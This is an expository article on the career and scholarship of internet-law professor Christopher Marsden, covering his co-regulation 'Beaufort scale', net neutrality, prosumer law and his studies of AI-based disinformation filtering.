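# Christopher T. Marsden: his career and his work on internet and AI law

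## Career and present role

Christopher T. Marsden is a British-trained legal scholar who holds a chair in artificial intelligence, technology and the law at Monash University in Melbourne, Australia. He has researched and taught internet law since 1995, according to *Christopher Marsden*, a short biography on the university's commentary site, Monash Lens. AI came late in his career. The first funded project to mention it in *Prof Chris Marsden*, his staff profile at the University of Sussex, an earlier employer, ran in 2018–19, more than twenty years after he entered the field. He therefore came to AI law with ideas he had already developed in work on digital television, internet access providers and online platforms, above all that governments and industry can share the work of regulating. Coursalytics' *Chris Marsden*, a copy of his own profile on an executive education site, lists a recorded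 talk titled "Artificial Intelligence co-regulation".

Co-regulation falls between statutory regulation and self-regulation. Under statutory regulation, a legislature makes the rules and public authorities enforce them. Under self-regulation, an industry or technical community writes and enforces its own rules. Under co-regulation, public authorities and private bodies share both tasks, and the state can step in.

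Marsden describes his subject as "regulation by code". He uses "code" broadly, to mean the legal rules, software design and social norms that control how people behave. For example, a copyright statute forbids unlicensed copying of music, a filter on a video platform can block the upload, and the members of a forum may shun anyone who does it.

Nearly all the published detail about Marsden's career comes from profiles that he or his employers wrote. They agree on the main posts but differ on a few dates.

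### From the LSE to Essex

Marsden earned two law degrees at the London School of Economics (LSE), an LL.B. in 1989 and an LL.M. in 1994. His doctorate is from the University of Essex, but the Sussex profile does not list the year.

His first dated academic post is a lectureship at the University of Warwick from 1997 to 2000, according to the author note to his 2011 book on co-regulation, as reproduced by the bookseller Abbey's. He worked on convergence, which meant that television, telephone and computer networks were starting to carry the same services, although each had its own laws and regulators. The Economic and Social Research Council, Britain's public funder of social science, paid for this research between 1998 and 2000, and he chaired its European Media Regulation Group in the same years. The author note also lists a research fellowship at Harvard University's Kennedy School in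 1999.

He then worked outside universities from 2000 to 2003, as a regulatory director and general counsel (a company's chief lawyer) at internet service providers and start-ups. His University of Sussex profile lists MCI WorldCom UK, the British arm of an American telecoms carrier, and a firm called Shortmedia under his commercial experience, but gives no dates for either. Under his government experience, it lists the Independent Television Commission, which used to license and regulate commercial television in Britain.

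The Sussex profile lists Oxford both among the universities where Marsden taught and researched and among his visiting fellowships, but gives no dates for either. The most likely period for the teaching and research is between his industry jobs and 2005. The European Commission funded his first project on self- and co-regulation in 2003–4, so he had at least returned to research by then.

From 2005 to 2007 he was a senior analyst at RAND Europe, the European arm of the American policy research institute. He worked on internet policy for governments and private clients, and contributed to a RAND study of co-regulation for the European Commission. While at RAND, he also had a British Academy grant to study copyright reform and Creative Commons licensing in the United Kingdom and Japan. Creative Commons licences are standard terms that authors use to permit reuse of their work in advance. He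 was also an industrial policy fellow at Cambridge University's Computer Laboratory from 2006 to 2008.

Marsden joined the Essex law school in 2007 as a senior lecturer and later became a professor there. He published two single-author books in consecutive years, one on co-regulation and one on net neutrality, the principle that internet access providers should treat all traffic alike, regardless of its source or content. His work on net neutrality brought him before policymakers. In 2010 he chaired a high-level conference on broadband policy for the EU presidency. In 2010 and 2013 he addressed a joint conference of the European Parliament and the Commission on the open internet. According to his profile, he was the only academic expert the organisers invited.

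While at Essex, Marsden also founded the European Internet Science network (EINS), which he co-directed. The EU funded it as a Network of Excellence under its Seventh Framework Programme, the research budget for 2007 to 2013. Such grants paid existing research groups in several countries to pool their work, rather than to carry out a particular project. According to the Sussex profile, Marsden worked on regulation and standards. Technical standards are the specifications that let networks and devices work together, and engineers in private bodies write most of the internet's. These standards have large public effects although no legislature votes on them, so they are an obvious subject for someone interested in self-regulation. The network outlasted his time at Essex, though sources differ on when it began. Monash Lens dates it to 2010–15, while the Sussex profile has the EU funding start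 in 2011.

### Sussex and the turn to AI

Marsden moved to the University of Sussex in 2013 as Professor of Internet Law and stayed until 2022. (His Sussex page gives his title as Professor of Media Law in the heading and Professor of Internet Law in the text.) His funded projects in these years broadly reflect a shift in his subject towards disinformation. The office of South Korea's prime minister funded work on net neutrality, privacy and cybercrime in 2013–14. The Commission's justice department then funded a project on open access to law, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich market economies, funded one on reform of telecoms and media law. The European Parliament funded a project on disinformation, AI and platform regulation in 2018–19, and the Commonwealth Secretariat funded one on election cybersecurity and disinformation in 2019–20.

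AI entered Marsden's funded work together with disinformation and platforms, subjects he has written about with the researcher Trisha Meyer. This built on his earlier work. Platforms already used software to decide which posts to show and which to remove, and he and the computer scientist Ian Brown had been asking for years who should set the rules for that software.

At Sussex, he directed the university's Information Law Group from 2013 or 2014 (profiles differ), then founded the Centre for Information Governance Research and directed it from 2018 to 2022. "Information governance" is a loose term for the rules by which states and organisations collect, keep and share information. While at Sussex, he also joined two large British research programmes as a co-investigator, a senior member of the team that holds the grant. One studied the governance and regulation of trustworthy autonomous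 systems, which are machines that act without constant human control. The other is the Centre for Inclusive Trade Policy. Coursalytics lists 2024 as the end of his role in the first and 2026 for the second.

Outside his main job, Marsden served from 2017 to 2019 on a stakeholder committee of Nominet, the private company that runs the .uk domain name registry. From 2021 he also belonged to a British government working group on research into digital markets.

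### Monash

Marsden moved to Australia in March 2022 and held a joint appointment at both universities until 27 May. He soon took on organising work at Monash. He was associate director for global governance at the Monash Data Futures Institute in 2023–4, according to PYMNTS's *Written By Chris Marsden*, an author biography on a payments news site. In 2023 he co-directed workshops by Monash and Warwick on the "Brussels effect" of the EU's AI Act, in which global companies or legislatures outside the EU adopt EU rules. TPRC's *Chris Marsden*, his speaker biography for a 2024 telecoms policy conference, also lists an April 2024 conference with Penn State University, "Human Futures in the Age of AI". He also served as an area chair of FAccT, a computer science conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, which is an unusual role for a law professor.

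According to his TPRC biography, Marsden has written more than 50 refereed articles and chapters and 11 book-length reports for international organisations. The biography also lists over 2,500 citations on Google Scholar and an h-index of 22, meaning that 22 of his works had at least 22 citations each.

He still holds the chair. Monash Law's *Academic staff* listed him among the professors in July 2026. In August 2026, its *Dean and Senior Management* named him as convenor of the Digital Law Group, with Paul Burgess as deputy convenor. Earlier pages call him the group's director. The change of title probably means little, because the same page uses "convenor" or "co-convenor" for the heads of most of the faculty's research groups, and there is no sign that anyone has replaced him.

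The group was new in November 2024. According to Monash Law's *Digital Law Group*, it sits in the law faculty but includes fellows and affiliates from other disciplines and universities. Its stated aims are mainly to connect researchers, help those early in their careers and build a community of doctoral students.

Its most visible product is an annual Digital Law Symposium. Marsden chaired the first, on 25 November 2024, which had panels on algorithmic regulation, AI and the law, and surveillance and privacy, and ended with an hour-long interview with Australia's privacy commissioner, Carly Kind. He hosted the second in 2025 with Maria O'Sullivan of Deakin University. Monash Law's *Digital Law Symposium showcases cross‑disciplinary expertise* reports that he closed a session on elections by calling for a comparative study of AI disinformation law. He said that Australia's compulsory voting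 and its different voting systems for the two houses of parliament "will not save us". Monash had an AI system draft the article and then corrected it, so the quotation may not be exact. The same article reports that, the following week, the newspaper *The Australian* named him the country's top researcher in technology law.

Sydney Law School and ADM+S, a research centre on automated decision-making, have taken over the Digital Law Symposium from Melbourne and scheduled the third for 30 November 2026. In ADM+S's announcement, *3rd Annual Digital Law Symposium*, the hosts invited papers on online safety, AI standards, privacy, copyright and the use of automated decisions by government and the courts. They issued the announcement before they had settled the programme, and it does not name Marsden.

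Two outside appointments from 2024 have reached or are reaching the end of their original terms. The first is a fellowship at the Columbia Institute for Tele-Information (CITI), a Columbia Business School centre for research on telecommunications and electronic media. Monash Law's *Professor Chris Marsden Appointed as Fellow at CITI* gives the term as two years, and PYMNTS gives the start as November 2024, so it would have run out in November 2026. Before then, the programme moved to Michigan State University, where Quello Center's *Digital Policy Forum* lists Marsden as a fellow for 2025–26 and 2026–27, so in substance he still has the fellowship under another name. The commitment is light. The fellows, who come from universities, government and companies, meet online once a month and may use what they hear but not say who said it.

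The second is a seat on the College of Experts of the Australian Research Council (ARC), the government body that funds much of the country's university research. Members choose outside assessors for grant applications, then score and rank the applications and recommend which to fund. Marsden is on the 2024 list published by the ARC (2025) and on the 2026 list, where he is one of 432 members and sits on the humanities and creative arts panel. The ARC appoints members for three years, so his term ends at the end of 2026. In early December, the 2026 list was still the newest on the ARC's site, and the ARC had not announced a renewal on the site.

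### Books

Marsden has written or co-written five monographs and edited two collections. The years and publishers here come from Coursalytics, but TPRC lists Hart as the publisher of the 1999 collection.

| Title | Year | Publisher | Co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Convergence in European Digital TV Regulation* | 1999 | Blackstone/OUP | edited collection |
| *Regulating the Global Information Society* | 2000 | Routledge | edited collection |
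| *Codifying Cyberspace* | 2007 | Routledge/Cavendish | Damian Tambini, Danilo Leonardi |
| *Net Neutrality: Towards a Co-regulatory Solution* | 2010 | Bloomsbury | none |
| *Internet Co-regulation: European Law, Regulatory Governance and Legitimacy in Cyberspace* | 2011 | Cambridge University Press | none |
| *Regulating Code* | 2013 | MIT Press | Ian Brown |
| *Network Neutrality: From Policy to Law to Regulation* | 2017 | Manchester University Press | none |

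## Co-regulation, measured by degree of state involvement

Much of Marsden's work rests on the idea that self-regulation and statutory regulation are two ends of a range, and that a scheme's place between them depends on how much pressure the government puts on it. He developed the idea in a study that RAND Europe led for the European Commission in 2007.

Before proposing a law, the Commission assesses its likely effects and compares it with other options, including doing nothing. The Commission's assessment methods suited statutory regulation, but private bodies already did much of the regulating on the internet, and officials had little guidance on how to take account of them. The Commission therefore asked RAND under what conditions self- or co-regulation would best help innovation while protecting safety, security and fundamental rights. The team included Marsden, the game theorist Jonathan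 Cave, Steve Simmons, Ian Brown and the legal scholar Lorna Woods.

### The RAND case studies

The team studied 21 bodies between June and September 2007. Marsden, Simmons and colleagues (2008), in *Options for and Effectiveness of Internet Self- and Co-Regulation Phase 2*, sorted them into four groups:

- infrastructure and standards bodies, such as the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards
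- bodies that deal with illegal or harmful material, such as Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a hotline for reporting child abuse images
- rating and consumer protection schemes for video, games and phone services
- newer arrangements, such as the social network Bebo, the virtual world Second Life and Creative Commons.

The researchers used the same template for every case to record who needed the body, who paid for it, how it made and enforced its rules, and what resulted. They had two and a half days for each, enough for a short literature review and two interviews, one with someone from the body and one with an outsider who knew it. A web survey received 316 replies across all 21 cases. Marsden and colleagues fairly call the results "snapshots".

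The choice of cases limits the findings more than the short visits do. Cave and Marsden (2008) explain in *Quis custodiet ipsos custodies in the Internet* that the team looked for interesting and innovative practice and did not try to represent Europe as a whole. Most of the European cases were in the north. The team also concentrated on self-regulation, because earlier studies had covered co-regulation of the media. Since most of the cases were examples of good practice, they cannot show how often self-regulation fails. In the final report, *Options for and Effectiveness of Internet Self- and Co-Regulation Phase 3*, the team made no final judgment on the bodies' relative performance.

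Most of the bodies studied were short of money, whatever their age. The better-funded ones provided something a market needed, such as domain names, had statutory backing to charge the industry, or earned more as their market grew. No form of governance stood out. The team could not conclude that a government advisory board or a separate funding council was necessary or sufficient, and standards bodies had used opposite models.

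National habits also affected the degree of state involvement. After a school shooting in Erfurt in 2002, Germany set up the KJM, a powerful commission that supervises how the industry protects minors. British firms faced similar crises but had so far fended off legislation.

Cave and Marsden concluded that there was no "magic bullet" in internet regulation. They recommended that the Commission always consider three alternatives to stronger statutory rules: leaving existing arrangements alone, encouraging new self-regulation, and setting up new co-regulation.

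### Why firms comply

Most self-regulatory bodies cannot enforce their rules by law, so Cave and Marsden used game theory to work out when members would obey them. In their model, the government first chooses whether to be strict, stepping in unless every firm complies, or permissive, tolerating some non-compliance. Two firms then decide independently whether to comply. The numbers below are illustrative profits, with the complying firm's profit first where only one complies.

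| Government's stance | Firms' situation | Both comply | Only one complies | Neither complies | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Low compliance costs | 1, 1 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | Full compliance |
| Strict | High compliance costs | −1, −1 | −2, 0 | 0, 0 | Government has to regulate |
| Permissive | Large reputation gain for a firm that complies | 2, 2 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 | Partial compliance |
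| Permissive | Moderate compliance costs | 1, 1 | −1, 2 | 0, 0 | Very little compliance |
| Permissive | High compliance costs, weak reputation gain | −1, −1 | −2, 1 | 0, 0 | Very little compliance |

When the government is permissive and costs are moderate, a firm whose rival complies earns 2 by breaking the rules and 1 by following them. If the rival breaks them, the firm earns 0 by doing the same and loses 1 by complying. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both firms break the rules and earn nothing, although each would earn 1 if both complied.

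Under a strict government with low costs, each firm still earns 1 if both comply, but a firm that cheats while its rival complies now earns 0 because the government steps in. This threat removes the reward for cheating but does not guarantee compliance, because if each firm expects the other to cheat, neither gains by complying alone.

Cave and Marsden matched some real schemes to the model. They expected full compliance with advertising standards and partial compliance with content rules for internet access providers. They called website trust marks and content labels "hollow" because the costs of complying outweighed the benefits.

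In a related model, the members of the body that enforces the rules profit from lax enforcement, so it investigates less often than customers would want, even if the penalties look adequate on paper. When the government watches and threatens to take over, the body tightens enforcement just enough to prevent that. This assumes that the industry has not captured the government's own regulator.

### The Beaufort scale

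If government pressure affects how well private bodies enforce their rules, a simple division into self- and co-regulation leaves out too much. The RAND team therefore split the range into 12 ideal types. Marsden named the ranking after the Beaufort scale of wind force, with government as the wind. In *The internet*, his written evidence to a parliamentary inquiry in 2018, he put a purely technical body such as the IETF at zero, or calm. The IETF has no formal members, and its working groups reach consensus on mailing lists that anyone can join. At the top he put co-regulation that Parliament had written into statute.

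His later accounts give different top numbers, 12 in the evidence to Parliament and 11 in his book chapter *The Regulated End of Internet Law* (2020). Twelve types counted from zero end at 11, so the 12 probably comes from the wind scale. Cave and Marsden called the 12 types a work in progress, to be tested against real bodies.

The case studies illustrate the range between the ends. Based on the facts the team recorded in 2007, six of the bodies would rank roughly as follows, from least to most government involvement.

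| Body | What it did | Government's part in 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| IETF | Wrote technical standards | None in setting the standards |
| ATVOD | Oversaw video on demand in Britain | No legal requirement, but a minister was to launch its new code |
| PEGI | Rated video games across Europe | No legal force, but a government advisory board and some Commission funding |
| IWF | Listed illegal material for British access providers to block | A minister threatened to make blocking compulsory |
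| NICAM | Rated films, television and other media in the Netherlands | Parliament gave it its mandate and received its reports |
| ICSTIS | Regulated premium-rate phone services in Britain | The communications regulator, Ofcom, approved its budget and strategy |

ICSTIS was a private body funded by a levy that network operators collected from service providers. It could fine a provider up to £250,000 or bar it from the market.

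Schemes can move a long way along the scale, as video on demand did. In 2006 the Commission wanted to extend its television rules to online video and asked RAND for evidence. RAND Europe's resulting brief, *Can Internet TV have frontiers*, lists Marsden as its contact. It advised against hasty action and favoured a flexible approach based on self- and co-regulation. Regulators already had about 1,000 European television channels to monitor, and RAND thought rules on harmful on-demand video would be nearly impossible to enforce without the industry's cooperation. It also thought quotas for European programmes made little sense where viewers chose from a catalogue.

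A year later, ATVOD was a voluntary association with six members and an extremely low profile. According to Marsden, the Digital Economy Act 2010 then made it part of a statutory scheme, and Ofcom later absorbed it. The shift from voluntary to public regulation of British video on demand took about a decade.

Nominet, the .uk registry, moved less far toward state involvement. Marsden's 2007 case study reports Nominet's reputation as an "exemplar" of non-profit self-regulation. It had about 3,000 members, most of them inactive, and a surplus of £16 million. Marsden describes the 2010 Act as telling Nominet to behave as a disinterested party. When he used this example in Parliament, he declared his unpaid seat on Nominet's stakeholder committee.

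Marsden calls these two cases de jure co-regulation, in which the state tells an industry by statute to "regulate or else". De facto co-regulation has no such statute, but a regulator uses its power informally. A telecoms company that depends on Ofcom's decisions about one part of its business will hesitate to refuse Ofcom a favour in another. The minister's threat over the IWF's blocking list worked in much the same way.

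De facto pressure makes the scale harder to use because it is less visible than a statute. Few people hear what a regulator tells a company in a meeting, so two observers could have good reasons to place the same voluntary code several points apart.

A scheme's position on the scale is also a poor guide to whether it works. Marsden has described some self-regulators as "Potemkin" bodies, after the sham villages. They had a website but few resources, no physical office and little sign of enforcement. Such a body would score low for government involvement, but so would the IETF, which runs well without it. In his 2020 chapter, Marsden wrote that Ofcom's analysis of self- and co-regulation had reached conclusions similar to those of the research he drew on. This is his own reading, but it suggests the approach made sense to a regulator that had to apply it.

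### Legitimacy and the courts

In 2003, before Marsden devised his scale, the European Parliament, Council and Commission agreed not to use self- or co-regulation where fundamental rights or important political choices were at stake. Taken literally, this would exclude much of what the RAND team studied, since blocking a website affects free speech and tracking its visitors affects privacy. Marsden and his colleagues took a less strict position, arguing that governments could leave free expression, privacy, copyright or crime to self-regulation only if they regularly reviewed the public interest.

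Marsden's 2011 book, *Internet Co-regulation*, treats co-regulation as a constitutional problem. Its second chapter, *Internet co-regulation and constitutionalism*, describes co-regulation as a complex interaction between general legislation and a self-regulatory body. A journal article with the same main title as the chapter is about how courts should respond. A co-regulatory body does part of the state's work but lacks the legitimacy that statute and public administration give a regulator. Someone whose website it blocks may also lack the remedies they would have against the state.

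It is unclear whether Britain's Human Rights Act would bind a body that blocks websites with a minister's encouragement. The Act binds public authorities, but it binds private bodies only when they perform public functions. In a 2001 case that Marsden cites, the Court of Appeal held that a housing association was performing a public function when it housed homeless people on a council's behalf. In 2007, a majority of the House of Lords held that a private care home was not performing one, although the council paid for the resident's place. Marsden welcomed signs that European courts were paying more attention to human rights when they reviewed co-regulation, and thought this long overdue. He argued that internet regulation could not sustain itself without constitutional protection for rights.

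The IWF began by asking access providers to remove particular items. By 2007 it also supplied a list for automatic blocking, which British Telecom and other providers applied to more than 90 per cent of home internet users. Marsden and colleagues accepted the claim that the IWF had helped drive child abuse images off British servers, but they also recorded serious and recurring concerns about free expression and access to justice.

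Legal scholars Benoît Frydman and Isabelle Rorive, whom Marsden quotes in his 2020 chapter, warned more broadly that the law on illegal content could produce an efficient system of private censorship. Under the EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000, a company that hosted other people's material was not liable for it if the company did not know the material was illegal and removed it quickly after finding out. The cheapest policy was therefore to delete whatever anyone complained about. The directive, unlike American copyright law, gave users no procedure for having material restored. Frydman and Rorive concluded that businesses should never set the limits of free speech.

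Marsden's answer is audit, which he has supported since his first Commission-funded project, at Oxford. That study found that the practice and effectiveness of self-regulation varied widely across Europe (Marsden 2005, *Information Society*). Its final report stated that imperfect self-regulation could be better than none, but that self-regulatory bodies would lose public trust if they were not open and accountable. It recommended "co-regulatory audit". Marsden and two Oxford colleagues, Damian Tambini and Danilo Leonardi, followed the report with *Codifying Cyberspace*, a book on the self-regulation of converging media.

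In his evidence to Parliament, Marsden again supported audited self-regulation, in which an independent party checks the results. He wanted the auditors to ask for examples of successful appeals, because companies would otherwise compete to show how much they had removed. This would expose careless deletion, but it only partly answers Frydman and Rorive's objection, because a company that applies its own rules fairly still decides what people may say.

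### Net neutrality as a test case

Marsden applied co-regulation most fully to net neutrality, the subject of two of his books. In the preface to the first, *Net Neutrality* (2010), he recalls that he and Cave advised Ofcom, British Telecom, Google, Microsoft and several governments while he was at RAND. He writes that they looked into net neutrality every time, although no client had asked them to. Their clients included companies on both sides of the dispute, since network operators wanted freedom to manage and price traffic while online services wanted equal treatment.

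Deep packet inspection lets an access provider read the contents of the data it carries as well as the address, and then speed the data up, slow it down or block it. The provider may do this to stop spam or to hold back a rival's video service. Outsiders cannot easily tell which purpose it has, and the provider knows far more about its network than any regulator. Cave and Marsden had identified this kind of imbalance as a reason to involve the industry, provided that its interests matched the public's closely enough. The book therefore proposed co-regulation.

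Copyright made this harder. In 2008 the British and French governments wanted access providers to police illegal copying. This was voluntary in theory, but providers that refused would face penalties. Cave and Marsden pointed out that the providers would bear the cost while copyright owners took most of the benefit. The owners could share their gains with the providers, but that would give the providers a financial reason to treat some content differently, which net neutrality is supposed to prevent.

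In Britain, the telecoms industry adopted a voluntary code on net neutrality and broadband speeds. Marsden cites it as an example of de facto co-regulation. Ofcom already regulated the companies in other areas, so in his view they had little real choice but to adopt it.

A code like this is easiest to agree on when a few large firms dominate the market, which is also when it can do the most harm to competition. Marsden warned Parliament that co-regulation of online platforms can entrench such firms. Rules for every company make it harder for new ones to enter, while rules for only the largest exempt some very unpleasant niche sites. Cave and Marsden suggested attaching conditions based on competition law so that a government could restrict or replace a body that abused its position, though this helps only if the government is willing to act.

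Governments may prefer a voluntary code because it lets ministers put off a difficult decision and blame the market if the results are poor. Cave and Marsden also warned that a government might back a scheme simply to shift costs onto industry. Marsden responds that doing nothing is itself a policy. The internet keeps changing while legislators wait, so an assessment should compare a new law with what companies are likely to do without one. This comparison makes the consequences of delay easier to see, though ministers can still choose to wait.

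The EU did legislate on net neutrality. Its 2015 Open Internet Regulation requires access providers to treat traffic equally, with exceptions such as reasonable traffic management, and national regulators enforce it. Marsden's second book on the subject, *Network Neutrality: From Policy to Law to Regulation* (2017), follows this change, as its subtitle indicates. He also sat on an advisory panel for a report on the EU's open internet rules.

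One of the hardest questions under the new law was zero rating, in which a mobile provider does not count data from certain services towards a customer's monthly allowance. Customers can then use a favoured music service without using up their allowance, while its competitors' data still counts, even though the provider blocks nothing. The regulation does not mention zero rating, and regulators at first judged each offer separately. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that zero-rated tariffs broke the duty to treat traffic equally.

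The EU therefore adopted binding law with public enforcement, which involved more state control than Marsden had proposed in 2010. His 2020 chapter still lists net neutrality among the fields where co-regulation became common in the 2000s. That description fits the period of voluntary codes well, but not the system that replaced them.

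## Regulating the software of platforms: work with Ian Brown and Trisha Meyer

Net neutrality rules partly regulate software, since they limit how an access provider may program its network to sort traffic. Marsden and Ian Brown, his colleague from the RAND study, applied the same idea to online platforms. *Regulating Code* (Brown and Marsden, 2013) argues that platforms govern their users through software, so an effective law must change how companies engineer that software. For example, if a social network makes new photographs public by default, most will probably stay public under a law that only requires a longer privacy notice, but not under one that requires private default settings.

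The idea that software regulates behaviour was already standard in internet law, largely because of the American scholar Lawrence Lessig. Brown and Marsden put more weight on the converse, that governments can regulate the software and sometimes must. Marsden later told the House of Lords that people treat this as a drastic step, although companies do it to each other all the time. Facebook, for example, controls other firms through its advertising platform.

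### Hard cases and prosumer law

Brown and Marsden tested their argument on five "hard cases": privacy, copyright, censorship, social networks and net neutrality. *Book Review*, by the legal scholar Mira Burri (2014), explains that for each case they first set out the social effects of the technology, the market failures and the rights at stake. They then identified the software that did the regulating and whether it ran on the network, on a device or in an application. Finally, they looked at which institutions and companies had influence, and what regulation had achieved. They wanted to know whether governments had moved from blunt bans to rules that worked technically and had some legitimacy.

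They found that markets supplied less privacy protection than society needed, and they favoured building it into products from the start. They thought copyright policy tended to protect creators at the expense of free expression and privacy. Rules that social network users made for themselves held up badly against commercial pressure to share data with advertisers. In a 2013 interview for Savirimuthu's *Our Digital Futures*, they also criticised secret blocking lists like the IWF's.

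Their remedy is prosumer law, named for people who both produce and consume, such as anyone who writes a blog or posts on a social network. Consumer law mainly protects people as buyers, and competition law usually applies after a dominant company has abused its position. Neither does much for someone who has spent years building an audience on a platform and cannot take it elsewhere. Prosumer law would use the relatively light tools of both fields to give users a real choice of platform, and would add state intervention where choice alone did not protect privacy, free expression or other rights.

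The main tool is interoperability, the ability of separate systems to work together. Email is interoperable, so a customer of one provider can write to a customer of another. Facebook's social network is not, so people who leave it can no longer reach their friends there. If Facebook had to exchange posts and messages with other networks, people could leave and stay in touch with those friends, and a rival with better privacy terms would have a chance to compete.

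Interoperability depends on technical standards, and Brown and Marsden wanted consumer groups and other civil society bodies to help set them. They knew that industry could dominate such talks, and gave the example of "Do Not Track", a proposed browser signal asking websites not to track the user. They said that advertising interests seemed to be doing all they could to block an effective standard, and that regulators might have to step in.

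Burri called the book an excellent overview but thought it too short for its ambitions, with only about twenty pages for each case. She thought it under-examined the two ideas behind its remedy. Interoperability helps innovation in some circumstances and hinders it in others, and nobody can set the best level in advance. Bringing more groups into rule-making had produced limited results and raised doubts about whom those groups answered to. She was also surprised that Brown and Marsden treated human rights as a single block, since rights often conflict. This is a serious gap in prosumer law, because protecting "prosumers" does not settle whose right should prevail when one user posts another's private messages.

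Alison Powell (2013), in *Book Review*, on a London School of Economics blog, called the central proposal "excellent and provocative" but found the prose sometimes muddled. She also thought the strong claims about human rights disappeared from parts of the book. A reviewer for the Technology Liberation Front (2013), a blog opposed to most internet regulation, objected that Brown and Marsden generally saw the state as benevolent. That is not quite fair, because in the interview with Savirimuthu they cited American and European copyright laws as evidence that special interests easily capture legislators. But the objection has some force, because those same legislators would have to pass prosumer law.

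### The 2018 evidence to the House of Lords

In May 2018, Marsden put several of these ideas to a House of Lords inquiry into internet regulation. Asked whether competition law would be enough if properly applied, he called himself "a heretic" and said no. Data protection was outside its scope. It was also aimed at durable monopolies, and platforms had grown so fast that a regulator would struggle to show their dominance was permanent. He thought that relying on competition law would only postpone dealing with the problem for ten years. In a 2017 column on Regulating Code, the book's blog, he had already noted that Google had put off an adverse decision over its shopping service for eight years.

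Marsden also doubted that transparency would achieve much, because most users do not read what platforms tell them and those who dislike the terms can only leave. He wanted replicability instead, an idea he took from the researchers Michael Veale, Reuben Binns and Max Van Kleek. An auditor would take the algorithm a company had used at a particular time, rerun it on the same data and check that it produced the same result. If a platform said that its filter had treated two political parties alike, it might publish a description of the filter to meet a transparency rule, whereas replicability would let an auditor rerun the filter on the same posts and count the removals for each party.

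Marsden compared this to checking a medical trial. Companies could still keep their algorithms secret from competitors, but he expected none to volunteer for audits, which would be expensive and might expose them to liability. Replicating a filter's results would not show whether they are fair, a limit he did not discuss. A biased filter gives the same biased result every time, so the auditor still needs a standard of fairness to judge it by.

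Marsden did not resolve whether to regulate every platform, which deters new entrants, or only the dominant ones, which leaves harmful niche sites unregulated. He also could not rely on competition to reward good behaviour. Bebo, one of the RAND case studies, had tried to follow European standards and was more child-friendly than its rivals, but it lost to Facebook.

### Disinformation and automated filtering

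The Lords also asked whether automated filters could make self-regulation effective. Marsden called this "an open question" and said the answer would be different the next year and the year after. He expected filters to wrongly flag a huge number of legitimate posts. Facebook and Google had just announced 50,000 more content moderators between them, which he took as a sign that they did not expect software to do the job alone.

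Marsden was also wary of hasty legislation. In the 2017 column, he wrote that regulation should "first do no harm" and recommended co-regulation as the best alternative to direct state control. He dismissed the "singularity", the idea of runaway machine intelligence, as a "non-problem", and thought parliamentary inquiries into AI were really about jobs.

Marsden and Trisha Meyer, a media scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, examined filtering in more detail for the European Parliament. Two of its members, Isabela Adinolfi and Stelios Kouloglou, requested the study, according to Kritikos (2019), the official responsible for it. The European Science-Media Hub's *STOA study* (2019) credits Brown with an "independent review", but "independent" is a generous description because he regularly wrote with Marsden.

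*Regulating disinformation with artificial intelligence* (Marsden and Meyer, 2019) draws on ten expert interviews and a survey of existing policies and technology. It uses a European Commission expert group's definition of disinformation as untrue or misleading information "designed, presented and promoted to intentionally cause public harm or for profit". Misinformation is unintentionally false, so telling the two apart requires judging intent, which is hard to do from a post alone.

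A voter might find a forged leaflet with the wrong election date and post a photograph of it to warn people not to believe it. A filter that recognises the leaflet would remove her post along with the forger's, because both contain the same image.

Marsden and Meyer thought software was better at finding automated "bot" accounts than at judging this kind of context. Facebook said that its software, rather than its users, had detected 99.5 per cent of the terrorist material it removed, but only 38 per cent of the hate speech. Marsden and Meyer pointed out that nobody had audited these figures. The figures also measure only whether software or users found the material first, so the voter's post could count as a success.

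Marsden and Meyer cited research in which fake news detectors were right 76 per cent of the time. This is too low for automatic removal. If 100 of 10,000 posts are disinformation and a detector is right 76 per cent of the time on both kinds of post, it catches 76 of the 100 but also flags 2,376 of the 9,900 legitimate posts. About 97 per cent of the posts it flags are therefore legitimate.

Human moderators would not solve the problem on their own. Many were low-paid subcontractors who might not know the culture behind the posts they judged.

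### Six policy options

Marsden and Meyer set out six options in order of increasing state involvement, much as on the Beaufort scale. The last column applies each option to the voter's post.

| Option | Who sets and enforces the rules | What the voter could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Status quo | Each company, under its own terms | Use any appeal the company offers |
| 1. Non-audited self-regulation | Industry, under a voluntary code | The same, though the company may publish figures on removals |
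| 2. Audited self-regulation | Industry, with regular independent audits | The same, but an auditor checks how the system works |
| 3. Formal self-regulator | An industry body that EU institutions recognise | Take the dispute to that body |
| 4. Co-regulation | Industry, under a code that a parliament or regulator approves | Appeal to an independent adjudicator |
| 5. Statutory regulation | A public regulator that licenses content providers and their moderation systems | Go to a tribunal, and then to the courts |

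They ruled out the status quo for Europe, where states have a duty to protect rights, and rated non-audited self-regulation worst overall. They also had doubts about audits, because they knew of no satisfactory example on the internet without the backing of formal regulation. But they thought legislation might be premature, partly because evidence of large-scale harm in Europe was inconclusive, and could endanger free expression. They made an exception for online election advertising, for which they gave statutory regulation a high score. Elsewhere they preferred collaboration under public scrutiny. Their doubts about audits imply that this would work only if companies expected legislation to follow if they failed.

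Marsden and Meyer wanted independent appeal and audit as soon as feasible. They said platforms should publish detailed policies, notify users of removals, hear appeals and report regularly, even when software made the decision. A person should check for a false positive before a platform suspends an account. An industry-wide "social media council", which a UN expert on free expression had proposed, could hear appeals. They advised against any regulation that encouraged more AI moderation without strong human review. Under these safeguards, the voter would learn that the platform had removed her post, and a person would read her warning and restore the post.

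In 2020 Marsden, Meyer and Brown developed the study into a journal article, *Platform values and democratic elections*. They counted more than 40 national laws against disinformation as of March 2019 and argued that governments were legislating ahead of the evidence. They thought neither governments nor companies should regulate disinformation alone. They proposed that companies design the rules for their own users, and that democratically legitimate regulators or legislatures approve those rules and monitor the results. They committed to co-regulation more clearly here than in the 2019 study. Marsden and Brown then wrote a book chapter with Veale (2021) on how states should deal with disinformation throughout the electoral cycle, drawing on research covering more than half the world's nations.

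### What has changed since 2020

The filters Marsden described in 2018 needed many labelled examples, and Facebook did not have enough to detect hate speech well outside English and Portuguese. Large language models can now apply a written policy to posts in many languages and take account of the words around an image. A modern filter would have a good chance of interpreting the voter's warning correctly. But mistakes remain common. In January 2025, Meta estimated that one or two in ten of its recent removals may have been wrong.

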